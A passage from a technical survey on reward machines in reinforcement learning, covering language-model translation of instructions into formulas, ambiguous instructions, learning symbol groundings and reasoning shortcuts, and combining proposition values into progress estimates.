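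On these templates, most errors came from matching phrases to the environment, and almost none came from temporal structure. Giving the language model a full description of the environment did not reliably help. With GPT-4.1-mini, the description raised the accuracy of single matches from 23.8% to 34.4% in the warehouse but lowered it from 67.4% to 27.9% for the traffic lights.

The bottom row probably overstates how many formulas were fully correct. In the warehouse, at most 13.0% of sentences had every phrase matched correctly, so it is very unlikely that 46.2% of the final formulas were right. English and colleagues report nine combined scores, one for each of three systems in each of three environments. Eight are identical to another of their measures, the share of formulas that gave the right result on both example traces, which a wrong formula can do by luck.

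The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which are small and now old. Newer models would probably match "long chair" to "bench" more often, so the results are better evidence of where translation goes wrong than of how often it does today.

### The Ground-Compose-Reinforce test

Most of the systems above produce temporal logic, but Li and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could write reward machines directly, without being trained to do so. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 an explanation of the output format, the five propositions with their meanings, and descriptions of the grid and the reward. Each model translated each of the four grid tasks five times, and Li and colleagues checked by hand whether each reward machine matched its description exactly.

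| Task | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence: red, green and blue triangles in order | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Loop: the same sequence, repeated for more reward | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Logic: all six objects, with both reds before any blue and both blues before any green | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safety: three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The machine that Li and colleagues wrote for Logic has 10 states and 18 transitions. Each colour needs four transitions because the agent can visit the triangle and the circle in either order. Six more transitions, one for each of the three states in the red stage and the three in the blue stage, end the episode if the agent reaches a colour too early. All five of GPT-4o's attempts were wrong by a single transition.

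If even one of the six transitions that end the episode were missing, the agent could break the rule at that point and still earn the full reward. Five runs are a small sample. A model that was right only 55% of the time would produce five correct machines in a row about 5% of the time.

The prompts removed most of the difficulty of interpreting the tasks. The prompt for Logic specifies that both reds must come before any blue, that the two shapes of a colour can come in either order, and that any mistake ends the episode with a reward of 0. It also supplies the propositions, which are named with the words used in the task. The test therefore shows that o3 could reliably turn a precise description into a machine of this size, but not that it could work out what someone meant by a casual request.

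The Safety task shows why this difference matters. In the paper's table of tasks, the agent should go to red, then blue, then green, but in the prompt the order is red, then green, then blue. Both models scored 5 of 5 because they followed the prompt, which gave no indication that the table had a different order.

An agent trained on the prompt's version would learn the wrong behaviour for the table's version. If it visited the red, blue and green circles in that order, the machine would not reward it until it went back to the blue circle.

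### ARM-FM: generating the labels as well

A correct reward machine is useless until something can detect its propositions. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, use a foundation model, a large pretrained model that handles many kinds of task, to write the machine and the code that detects its propositions. The process works as follows:

1. A person supplies a description of the task and a picture of the environment.
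2. The foundation model writes a reward machine, with small rewards for progress such as picking up a key.
3. It writes the labelling function as Python code that checks, for example, whether the agent is holding the key.
4. It describes each machine state in a short instruction, such as "Pick up a blue key".
5. A second model criticises the result and the first revises it, over several rounds. A person can take the critic's place.
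6. During training, the code labels each observation and updates the machine. The agent's reward is the sum of the environment's own reward and the machine's.

The policy receives the machine state as an embedding of that state's instruction rather than as an arbitrary number. The embedding is a list of numbers that represents the instruction's meaning. "Pick up a blue key" and "Pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so what the agent learns about one can help with the other, even in a different task.

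Creus Castanver and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the machines for most of their experiments, with three training runs each. On three long tasks in a grid of locked rooms, their agent earned nearly the maximum reward. Standard reinforcement learning, a curiosity-driven agent and a language model that chose the actions directly made no progress. In a 3D world modelled on Minecraft, the agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond barely progressed. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the generated machines usually raised the success rate.

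In another test, a single agent learned ten grid tasks at once and kept performing well only if it had both the machine's rewards and the embeddings. An agent also solved a new task without further training. The foundation model wrote a new machine for the task, with steps that resembled ones the agent had already practised.

These results show that the generated machines helped the agent learn, but do not show that they matched the instructions. The environment's own reward still defined success, so the machine only had to guide the agent towards it. Li and colleagues' setting has no such outside reward to correct a bad machine.

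People also had to fix some of the machines. In one task, GPT-4o's machine did not account for the agent dropping the key after picking it up, so it would have recorded progress that the agent had lost. In another, the rewards were too rare to learn from until a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. On the robot-arm tasks, agents learned to grasp the object without moving it to its destination, so a person had to rescale the rewards.

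The robot-arm failure occurred even though the machines satisfied a condition meant to keep the rewards safe. The condition requires that no loop through the machine gives a net positive reward and that the final reward outweighs all earlier ones. In the corrected key task, for example, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.1 and dropping it gives -0.1. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that, under this condition, the best policy for the combined reward is also best for the original task. But their argument is about the best possible policy, and an agent can get stuck on a worse one while learning.

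In a larger test of generation quality, open-weight models of different sizes wrote machines and labelling code for 1,000 grid tasks, and another language model judged the results. Larger models were correct more often. Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct labelling code. Labelling code is easier to write in simulation, where the robot arm's observations already list the positions of the gripper and the objects. To recognise a key in a camera image, the code would need a trained model.

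### One instruction, two formulas

Some instructions have no single correct translation. Suppose someone tells the grid agent to "go to a red object or a blue object and then a green one". The green object could be required in both cases, or only after the blue one:

$$A = F((\text{red} \vee \text{blue}) \wedge F\,\text{green})$$

$$B = F\,\text{red} \vee F(\text{blue} \wedge F\,\text{green})$$

| Objects visited | A | B |
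|---|---|---|
| Red, then green | satisfied | satisfied |
| Blue, then green | satisfied | satisfied |
| Red only | violated | satisfied |
| Blue only | violated | violated |

Both are reasonable readings of the English, but rewards based on them would lead agents to behave differently. An agent rewarded for B that starts near a red object would go to it and stop. If the speaker meant A, the agent would collect its full reward without finishing the task.

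Another kind of ambiguity appears in "Every agent can prevent a breach", an example from *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta et al., 2026). This could mean that there is one breach that every agent can prevent, or that each agent can prevent some breach, perhaps a different one.

When an instruction is ambiguous, a translator can produce several candidate formulas. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a rule-based method for doing this. The method handles instructions to reach or avoid places, as well as alternatives, sequences, and modifiers that could attach to different words. The instruction must state its time limits, and someone still has to choose among the candidates.

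One way to choose is to translate the formula back into English and compare it with the original sentence. Schön and colleagues used an automated version of this check to filter their training data. Claude Opus 5.5 paraphrased sentences whose formulas were known, and a separate call to the same model translated each paraphrase back into a formula. The result was equivalent to the original formula for 7,488 of 7,780 paraphrases, and they discarded the rest. This check catches careless errors but can miss a misunderstanding that affects both calls. When a person makes the comparison, the wording of the English translation also matters. If the program translated B back into the original sentence, the user would approve it without noticing the problem. A translation such as "Either go to a red object and stop there, or go to a blue object and then a green one" would reveal the problem.

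Example runs are often easier to judge than formulas. Every run that satisfies formula A also satisfies formula B, so showing the user successful runs for A can't reveal which formula they meant. A run that visits only a red object satisfies B but not A, and software can find such a run by searching for one that satisfies B ∧ ¬A. The user then only has to say whether that run should count as a success, which requires no knowledge of logic.

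The program can also ask the user to clarify, as the conformal method does and as *ClarifySTL* (2026) proposes for signal temporal logic. This works only if the program detects that the instruction is ambiguous. A language model that outputs formula B every time will look certain, even though half of its users may have meant A.

A question about an example run could also have exposed the swapped colours in the Safety prompt. Someone who wanted red, then blue, then green would have objected on seeing that visiting the three circles in that order earned no reward.

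## Learning what the symbols mean from data

After the instruction is translated, the agent still needs labels for which symbols are true in each observation. Code can compute these labels if the observations already list the positions of objects. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* describes machines that need no separate labelling function, because their edges carry formulas over the raw observation, such as a minimum height for a box. When the observations are camera images, neither option is practical, and the agent has to learn the labelling function from data.

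An agent can learn which propositions are true in a state from two kinds of supervision. Someone can label recorded states with the propositions that are true in them. Or the environment can give the true reward for a task whose reward machine the agent already has, and the agent can search for labels that would explain those rewards. Using labeled states requires more annotation, while using rewards requires something that can already score the task.

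### From labelled states to self-generated rewards

Ground-Compose-Reinforce uses labels. Li and colleagues assume a fixed dataset

$$D = \{(\tau^i, \omega^i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

where $\tau^i$ is a trajectory and $\omega^i$ lists the true label of each state in it. They write $L^*$ for the true labelling function and $\hat{L}$ for the one that the agent learns.

The grounding phase is ordinary supervised learning. For the grid, $\hat{L}$ is a small neural network with about 270,000 adjustable weights and five outputs, one per proposition. Each output is a yes-or-no classifier. If $p_x(s)$ is the probability that the network assigns to proposition $x$ in state $s$, and $y_x$ is 1 if $x$ is true there and 0 if not, training reduces the sum

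$$-\sum_{x \in AP} \left[\, y_x \log p_x(s) + (1 - y_x) \log (1 - p_x(s)) \,\right]$$

over the dataset. This loss is largest where the network is confident and wrong.

The agent can then learn any task that someone writes as a reward machine over the same propositions. The basic algorithm runs as follows:

1. The agent starts with an arbitrary policy $\pi(a \mid s, u)$.
2. At the start of an episode, it observes the state $s$ and sets the machine to its initial state.
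3. It chooses an action from its policy, carries it out and observes the next state $s'$.
4. It computes the label $\hat{\omega} = \hat{L}(s')$.
5. It looks up the next machine state $u' = \delta_u(u, \hat{\omega})$ and the reward $r = \delta_r(u, \hat{\omega})$.
6. It updates its policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 until the machine reaches a terminal state, then begins a new episode.

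The environment supplies only observations, and the reward comes entirely from steps 4 and 5. Suppose the task is to visit a triangle and a circle in either order. When the agent reaches a blue circle, the outputs for "blue" and "circle" should be close to 1, so the label is {blue, circle}. The machine moves to "circle visited" and gives a reward of 0. When the agent later reaches a red triangle, the machine gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Li and colleagues let the agent practise for as many episodes as it needs, and use the true labels only to score the result.

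### What the training data contain

For the grid, Li and colleagues recorded 5,000 trajectories of 100 random moves each, which gives about 500,000 states, each with five yes-or-no labels. If random moves spread the agent evenly over the 64 squares, it stands on one of the two red objects in about 16,000 of those states. Completed tasks are much rarer. Only about 4% of the trajectories visit the red, green and blue triangles in order, and almost none visit all six objects in the colour order that the Logic task requires.

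The other environment, DrawerWorld, is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. It has eleven propositions: whether each drawer is open (two), whether the arm has lifted each box (three), and whether each box is in each drawer (six). Random movements would almost never lift a box, so Li and colleagues operated the arm by hand to record 350 trajectories. They opened and closed drawers and moved boxes. They also deliberately included mistakes, such as failing to grip a box or dropping it, and actions irrelevant to the later tasks, such as throwing a box off the table. The arm directly handles at most one box in each trajectory, although in a few it bumps into another while moving the first.

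The figure of 350 understates the amount of labelling, because every step has eleven yes-or-no labels. In one trajectory, the agent holds the red box for 736 steps, which alone require more than 8,000 labels. A person could label long stretches at once, since the labels rarely change from one step to the next. In the experiment, however, a hand-written function produced all the labels, so the results show what an agent can learn from labels without mistakes. For settings without such a function, Li and colleagues suggest crowdsourced annotation or self-supervised learning, and a vision-language model could also provide the labels.

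The observations were also easier to interpret than camera images. The grid's 8 × 8 × 6 array could hold one layer per colour, one per shape and one for the agent. If Li and colleagues laid it out that way, "red" is true exactly when the agent's layer and the red layer mark the same square. Each DrawerWorld observation is a list of 78 numbers giving the positions of the gripper and the objects. A network can detect whether the arm has lifted a box largely from the box's height and its distance from the gripper. The experiments support the premise that an agent can ground symbols from limited data, but only for clean observations and perfect labels.

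### Covering states instead of trajectories

Li and colleagues expect the learned symbols to work in new tasks because the labelling function $\hat{L}$ labels each state separately, while the reward machine tracks what has happened so far. $\hat{L}$ only has to distinguish seven kinds of state, one for each of the grid's six objects and one for an empty square. A model that predicts rewards from whole histories would also have to account for the order of visits, and an agent can visit the six objects in 720 different orders.

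The data still cannot contain every state. Six different objects can occupy 64 squares in about 54 billion ways, and 5,000 trajectories show at most 5,000 of them. The network has to generalise to the rest, which is feasible because the truth of "red" depends only on the square where the agent stands. Propositions usually depend on a few features of the state, and the data only need to cover those features if the network has learned to ignore the others. Otherwise, an unfamiliar arrangement of irrelevant objects can change its output.

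Two boxes in one drawer are a good test case for the argument, which relies on the difference between data that include a state and data that show how to reach it. No trajectory in the robot data shows the arm putting a second box into a drawer. But Li and colleagues started each recording from a random arrangement of drawers and boxes, so some recordings may have begun with two boxes in the same drawer. If so, the data include this state even though nobody demonstrated how to reach it.

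If no recording began that way, the network has to combine what it learned about each box separately. It might succeed when the boxes lie side by side, because each is in a familiar position. If the second box lands on top of the first, it may sit at a height inside the drawer that appears in no recording. Even the relevant features are then new, so learning to ignore the other box would not help.

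In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) warn that ruling out a wrong grounding can, in the worst case, require labels for every combination of concepts. A flexible network can fit all the combinations in its training data and still be wrong on the rest. Eleven propositions have 2,048 combinations of truth values, although many are physically impossible. One remedy is to make the network process each object separately, so that what it learns about one object carries over to new combinations. Li and colleagues' robot network instead takes the objects' positions together as one input.

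None of their three robot tasks requires putting a box in a drawer, so the experiments do not settle this case. But their agents learned to lift all three boxes in turn, which suggests the "lifted" labels stayed reliable after the arm moved other boxes.

### Learning symbols from the reward

*Visual Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, 2023) showed how an agent can learn what the symbols mean without labeled states, using the reward machine and the true reward from the environment. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) developed the method further.

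Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but an ordinary reward machine reacts only when a label flips from false to true. The method therefore replaces definite labels with probabilities. A network looks at the observation at step $t$ and outputs a probability $p_t[i]$ for each symbol $i$. The machine state becomes a list of probabilities $q_t$, one for each state the machine could be in:

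$$q_t = \sum_i p_t[i]\,(q_{t-1} M_i), \qquad \hat{r}_t = q_t M_r$$

The matrix $M_i$ encodes where symbol $i$ takes the machine from each state, $M_r$ encodes the reward for each state, and $\hat{r}_t$ gives the predicted probability of each possible reward.

For example, suppose an agent has collected nothing so far and the network rates the next image as 70% gem, 20% lava and 10% empty. The machine then has a 70% probability of being in the state "has the gem", 20% of being in "failed" and 10% of staying where it was. If the environment gives the reward for failing, training adjusts the network to give this image a higher probability of lava. The same calculation runs back through every step of the episode, so a late reward can also correct an early label.

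*Visual Reward Machines* tested this on a small grid inspired by Minecraft. The agent had to collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then go to a door, while avoiding lava. The data consisted of 40 simulated episodes of 30 images each, with 20% held back for testing. The network learned to predict sequences of rewards correctly. An end-to-end network reached only 40% accuracy on the same sequences, mainly because it almost never predicted the two rarest rewards. However, the successful network could not reliably tell a gem from a pickaxe.

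### Why two symbols can stay interchangeable

The reason is a symmetry in the task. This table compares a network that labels both items correctly with one that always swaps them. Each pair of numbers shows how many items the machine still requires after the first and second visits.

| Task | Items visited | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem and pickaxe, any order | Gem, pickaxe | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
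| Gem and pickaxe, any order | Pickaxe, gem | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Gem, then pickaxe | Gem, pickaxe | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Gem, then pickaxe | Pickaxe, gem | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the order doesn't matter, both networks predict the same rewards for every possible run, so no amount of data can show which is right. If the order matters, a single run can reveal the swap.

Marconato and colleagues call such a wrong but successful grounding a reasoning shortcut. It does no harm until the task changes. In their example, a car learns to stop for pedestrians and red lights. Because the rule is the same for both, the car may label pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. If a new rule allows it to proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, it could drive into someone. Shortcuts are therefore a serious problem for an approach meant to reuse its symbols in new tasks.

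Umili and colleagues count the shortcuts that a task allows even with unlimited data. With five symbols, exactly one of which is true at each step, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways to replace each symbol with one of the five. They count the replacements that leave the task's meaning unchanged, including the correct one, which replaces each symbol with itself.

| Task over the symbols a, b, c, d and e | Replacements that fit |
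|---|---|
| Visit a and b in any order | $2 \times 3^3 = 54$ |
| Visit a, then b | $3^3 = 27$ |
| Visit a, b and c in any order | $6 \times 2^2 = 24$ |
| Visit a and b in any order, avoid c | $2 \times 2^2 = 8$ |
| Visit a, then b, avoid c | $2^2 = 4$ |

In the first row, a and b can keep their places or swap, which gives the factor of 2. Each of the other three symbols can stand for any of those three, because the task never mentions them. Requiring an order or giving the agent something to avoid removes most of the alternatives. A program by Umili and colleagues finds these replacements in about a second or less per task, while checking every possible replacement takes several minutes. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) also traces shortcuts to symmetries and examines when a set of constraints leaves only the intended meaning.

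An agent's real experience can leave even more possible meanings for the symbols. Suppose the task is to visit three items in any order, with a reward only at the end. Umili and colleagues point out that the network then learns nothing from a failed episode, and learns from a successful one only that the last image shows one of the three items. They therefore used a reward that rises each time the machine gets closer to its goal. With this extra information, agents in *Neural Reward Machines* earned almost as much reward as agents with the true labels, and usually far more than agents with a recurrent network.

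The items never moved in those experiments, however, so the network could simply memorise which position went with which symbol.

### Using less information, or a hint

Some methods are given even less information. The method in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) learns both the reward machine and the meanings of the symbols from rewards, and generally outperforms recurrent networks. It still needs to be given the number of symbols. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies a related problem in which both the machine and the labelling function are unknown. In *Time to Reason*, the learner knows the formula but is told only whether each whole sequence of images satisfies it.

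Learning the machine from rewards produces symbols without names, so anyone writing a new task about the gem must first work out which symbol, if any, stands for it.

A language model can hint at what a name should mean. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2025) taught agents spatial relations such as "left of" in three Atari games. They report that training for reward alone often leads to poor or uninterpretable meanings, so their system gets a generic version of each relation from a language model and penalises the agent for departing from it. The agent can still adapt the meaning to the game. In Kangaroo, for instance, being "left of the ladder" is useful only when the player is on the same platform as the ladder.

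### Many tasks at once

Training on several tasks can remove shortcuts that each task allows on its own. "Visit a, then b" fixes the meanings of a and b but lets c, d and e stand for one another, which leaves 27 possible labelings. "Visit c, then d" also leaves 27, but it fixes c and d instead. Only the correct labeling fits both tasks, because the first task rules out e standing for a or b, and the second rules out e standing for c or d.

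In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained one labelling network and one policy together on 10,000 LTL formulas. The policy takes the image and the remaining part of the formula as input, so it can attempt formulas it wasn't trained on. The reward is 1 once the run guarantees that the formula is true, −1 once it guarantees that the formula is false, and 0 otherwise.

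The labelling network learns from the same episodes as the policy, using the method from *Neural Reward Machines* with a separate machine for each formula. Pannacci and colleagues keep the episodes with a reward of 1 or −1. They also keep episodes in which the predicted labels implied that the task was over but the environment gave no reward, because these reveal a labelling mistake.

The experiments used two environments. The first is a 7 × 7 grid with five kinds of item, which the agent sees as a 56 × 56 pixel colour image. The second, FlatWorld, is a continuous plane with coloured circular zones. The items and zones move to new random positions in every episode, so the network can't succeed by memorising locations. In ordering tasks, the agent has to complete one or more sequences of visits. In avoidance tasks, it also has to stay away from one kind of item or zone until it finishes.

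The two baselines were an agent given the true labels and a 2020 method by Kuo and colleagues, which also works without labels. That method trains a small network for every symbol and operator and connects them according to the formula's structure. The table shows average returns over five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each. The formulas in the rows for longer and additional sequences are more complex than any in training.

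| Environment and task | Learned labels | True labels | Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordering | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, ordering, longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, ordering, more sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| Grid, avoidance | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, avoidance, longer sequences | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Grid, avoidance, more sequences | 0.962 | 0.964 | −0.012 |
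| FlatWorld, ordering | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| FlatWorld, ordering, longer sequences | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.805 |
| FlatWorld, ordering, more sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |

In the grid, the labelling network converged within a million steps, only 5% of the training run. It learned faster on avoidance tasks, where touching the forbidden item gives an immediate reward of −1, than on ordering tasks, which give a reward only when the agent completes the whole formula.

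FlatWorld was harder because the network has to distinguish between an agent just inside a zone and one just outside it. The network's accuracy exceeded 95% but did not reach 100%. On formulas with more sequences, the agent using the network's labels failed 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the agent with true labels. All the methods failed at FlatWorld's avoidance tasks, with average returns of about zero or below. The agent with true labels failed too, so wrong labels were not the main cause.

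These results are the best evidence here that an agent can learn symbols from images without anyone labelling them, but they rely on the simplifying assumption that exactly one symbol is true at each step. This assumption does not hold in Li and colleagues' grid whenever the agent reaches a red triangle. Pannacci and colleagues note that one can treat each combination of propositions as a separate symbol. That works for the grid, which has only seven combinations, but DrawerWorld's eleven propositions could require hundreds. All the symbols in Pannacci and colleagues' tests describe where the agent is, and they list other kinds of meaning as future work.

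The method also needs a correct reward for every training task. In a simulator, a program can compute this reward from the true labels, but only if someone has already written the labelling function that the agent is supposed to learn. Without a simulator, a person would have to watch each episode and report when the agent had completed the task or broken a rule. That is far less work per episode than labelling every state, but it could mean watching many episodes, because the labelling network needed up to a million steps of experience in the grid. Li and colleagues' agent needs people only for the original dataset, and can then practise new tasks without anyone watching.

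## Combining symbol values into a progress signal for any task

An agent can learn from its attempts only if some earn more reward than others. In one DrawerWorld task, Pickup-Each-Box, the robot arm earns a reward of 1 for lifting the red box, then the blue one, then the green one, and 0 for anything less. An arm that moves at random almost never grips a box, so every attempt earns 0 and the rewards provide no basis for choosing one action over another. Li and colleagues call this propositional sparsity, because the propositions hardly ever change while the agent explores.

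Earlier work rewarded the agent for progress through the reward machine. Camacho and colleagues computed a value for each machine state and derived extra rewards from changes in that value. This helps in the grid, where random moves often reach a red object. For the arm, the machine's first transition occurs only once the red box is in the air, so the agent gets no extra reward until it lifts the box, which it cannot do. Agents that Li and colleagues trained this way received no reward on the robot tasks.

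The arm needs a number that rises as the gripper nears the red box. Li and colleagues use an estimate of $V(s,u)$, the best return the agent can expect from environment state $s$ and machine state $u$, and reward the agent when the estimate goes up. Their data may contain no successful run of the task, so they cannot learn this value directly. They compute it from simpler values that they can learn from the data.

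### A value for each proposition and its negation

Take the simplest possible task: reach any state where a formula $\varphi$ is true. The agent earns 1 when it gets there, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. If it arrives after $K$ steps, its discounted return is $\gamma^K$. If it never arrives, $K$ is infinite and the return is 0. The value of the task is therefore the expected discount under the best policy:

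$$V_\varphi(s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^K]$$

This one number reflects both speed and reliability. With $\gamma = 0.97$, a red object that the agent is sure to reach in 10 steps has a value of $0.97^{10} = 0.737$. If the agent has only an 80% chance of reaching it in 10 steps and otherwise never does, the value is $0.8 \times 0.737 = 0.590$.

A primitive value function estimates $V_\varphi$ where $\varphi$ is a single proposition or its negation. There are ten of these functions for the grid's five propositions and 22 for DrawerWorld's eleven. One neural network outputs all of them at once and learns from the same labelled trajectories as the labelling function.

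For the grid, Li and colleagues trained the network with fitted Q-iteration, an offline method that passes value backwards through recorded steps. A square next to a red object gets a high value, the squares next to that one get slightly lower values, and so on. The steps can come from different trajectories, so the network can learn short routes from data in which the agent only moved at random.

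For the robot, Li and colleagues instead trained the network to predict the return that followed each recorded state, based on how long the proposition took to become true. The predictions therefore reflect how quickly the person operating the arm made the proposition true, which may be slower than the best possible policy. A more advanced offline method, MCQ, did worse, which they attributed to the small dataset.

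Either way, the data must contain examples of the event. The method saves the agent from having to discover how to lift a box only because a person has already shown it in the 350 robot trajectories. Without those examples, the value of "lifted" would be zero everywhere and would not help the agent.

### Minimum for "and", maximum for "or"

An edge of a reward machine usually carries a formula, such as red ∧ triangle. With five propositions, a formula's truth table has $2^5 = 32$ rows. The formula can be true or false in each row, so there are $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) formulas with different meanings, which is far too many to learn a value function for each.

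Li and colleagues first rewrite the formula as an "or" of "and"s, which is always possible. They then borrow two rules from fuzzy logic:

$$V_{\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2}(s) \approx \min\big(V_{\varphi_1}(s),\, V_{\varphi_2}(s)\big), \qquad V_{\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2}(s) \approx \max\big(V_{\varphi_1}(s),\, V_{\varphi_2}(s)\big)$$

The ten learned functions now replace all $2^{32}$. That number somewhat overstates the variety in the grid, where only seven labels ever occur, so only $2^7 = 128$ formulas differ in any state the agent can visit.

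Suppose the task is to reach the red, green and blue triangles in that order, and the agent is looking for the red one. The nearest red object is a circle two steps away, the nearest triangle is a green one a single step away, and the red triangle is six steps away. The minimum rule gives

$$\min(0.97^2,\ 0.97^1) = 0.941$$

The true value is $0.97^6 = 0.833$. The rule is too optimistic because the two functions refer to different objects.

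### A value for each machine state

Reaching the red triangle earns no reward by itself. It matters because it moves the machine closer to paying out, so the agent also needs a value for each machine state. Li and colleagues compute one that ignores where the agent is, using value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeats an update until the numbers settle:

$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{\langle u, u', \varphi, r \rangle} \gamma_M \big(r + v(u')\big)$$

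The maximum runs over the edges that leave $u$, and terminal states keep the value 0. The machine discount $\gamma_M$ is much smaller than $\gamma$ because one transition can take many steps. It is $0.97^{10} = 0.737$ in the grid, which corresponds to ten steps per transition, and $0.9975^{400} = 0.367$ for the robot, which corresponds to 400.

| Machine state | Triangles still to reach | Value $v(u)$ |
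|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Red, green, blue | $0.737 \times (0 + 0.544) = 0.401$ |
| $u_1$ | Green, blue | $0.737 \times (0 + 0.737) = 0.544$ |
| $u_2$ | Blue | $0.737 \times (1 + 0) = 0.737$ |
| Done | None | 0 |

Ten steps is a cautious guess, since two random squares of an 8 × 8 grid are about five steps apart on average. The caution helps because when the agent completes a stage, its next target may be far away, and the estimate could fall just as the agent succeeds. With these numbers, the estimate falls only if the next triangle is more than 11 steps away.

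### The combined estimate

To combine the two kinds of value, Li and colleagues treat each edge as a small project. If the agent needs $K$ steps to satisfy the edge's formula $\varphi$, it then receives the reward $r$ and finds itself in the machine state $u'$. The project's expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^K (r + \gamma v(u'))\big] = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^K]\,(r + \gamma v(u')) = V_\varphi(s)\,(r + \gamma v(u'))$$

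The first equality holds because $v(u')$ does not depend on when or where the agent arrives, which is why the machine values had to ignore the environment. The agent can choose which edge to aim for, so the estimate takes the best one:

$$V(s,u) \approx \max_{\langle u, u', \varphi, r \rangle} V_\varphi(s)\,\big(r + \gamma v(u')\big)$$

In the example, the only edge out of $u_0$ has $r = 0$ and leads to $u_1$, so the second factor is $0.97 \times 0.544 = 0.527$.

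| | Minimum rule | Exact value of reaching the red triangle |
|---|---|---|
| $V_\varphi(s)$ | 0.941 | 0.833 |
| $V(s, u_0)$ | $0.941 \times 0.527 = 0.496$ | $0.833 \times 0.527 = 0.439$ |

The error of 13% carries through unchanged.

Some machines also pay a reward at every step that the agent stays in a state. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 per step until it leaves a patch of lava. If the largest such reward is $r_{stay}$, they add the discounted sum of the payments before the agent leaves:

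$$r_{stay}\,\frac{1 - V_\varphi(s)}{1 - \gamma}$$

With an exit five steps away and $\gamma = 0.97$, this comes to −4.71 rather than −5, because later losses count for less.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues reuse the minimum and maximum rules in RM-VLM, but a vision-language model estimates the progress towards each proposition, without any training on labelled trajectories. They also change the combined estimate:

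$$V(s,u) = \max_{\langle u, u', \varphi, r \rangle} \Big[ \big(1 - V_\varphi(s)\big)\, v(u) + V_\varphi(s)\,\big(r + \gamma v(u')\big) \Big]$$

An agent that is far from satisfying any edge now has the value $v(u)$ instead of a value near zero. In the example, the two columns of the table become 0.520 and 0.506, so the error drops below 3%. But the useful signal also shrinks, because the estimate can rise only from 0.401 to 0.527 as the agent approaches the triangle, compared with 0 to 0.527 in Li and colleagues' version. Since error and signal both fall by a factor of about four, the minimum rule still points the agent in the wrong direction.

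### When the rules are wrong

By comparing arrival times, Li and colleagues prove that each rule can err in only one direction. Any run that satisfies $\varphi_1$ at some step has also satisfied $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$ by that step, so the agent reaches the "or" at least as soon as either part. The true value of the "or" is therefore at least the maximum of the parts' values, and the maximum rule never overestimates it. Any run that satisfies $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ has satisfied each part by then, so the true value of the "and" is at most the minimum of the parts' values, and the minimum rule never underestimates it.

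The extreme case for "or" is "X or not X", which is always true. For example, suppose a coin flip opens or shuts a door for good at the first step. Reaching "open" and reaching "shut" each have a value of $0.5 \times 0.97 = 0.485$. The maximum rule therefore gives 0.485 for "open or shut", but the agent is certain to satisfy this condition at the first step, so the true value is 0.97.

This error can occur only when actions have random outcomes. If every action is deterministic, the fastest route to $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$ ends in a state where at least one of the two is true, and the value of reaching that one equals the value of reaching the disjunction. The maximum rule is then exact, provided the values it starts from are exact.

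The "and" error has no such limit. No object in the grid is both red and green, so the true value of reaching red ∧ green is 0 everywhere. When the agent is two steps from a red object and next to a green one, the minimum rule gives 0.941, because the two values contain no information about whether the conditions exclude each other.

Overestimates can also steer the agent away from its goal. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the green triangle and the red circle lie to the agent's left and the red triangle lies to its right, with every other triangle further off. This is what the minimum rule gives as the agent walks towards the red triangle:

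| Steps taken | Nearest red | Nearest triangle | Minimum rule | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.941 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.913 | 0.859 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The estimate falls for the first two steps, although the agent is walking the right way. A step to the left, onto the green triangle, would raise it to 0.970. In the grid, an agent that explores at random will get past such a dip often enough to learn the right path, but a robot arm might not. The minimum rule is the one most likely to corrupt the progress signal, but Pickup-Each-Box, the task that most needs that signal, tests the rule only weakly because each of its stages depends on a single proposition.

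The estimate also wrongly assumes that an agent heading for one edge will never trigger a different one on the way. In the Safety task, touching a triangle ends the episode with −1, but the estimate counts only the steps to the red circle, even though the shortest route may cross a triangle.

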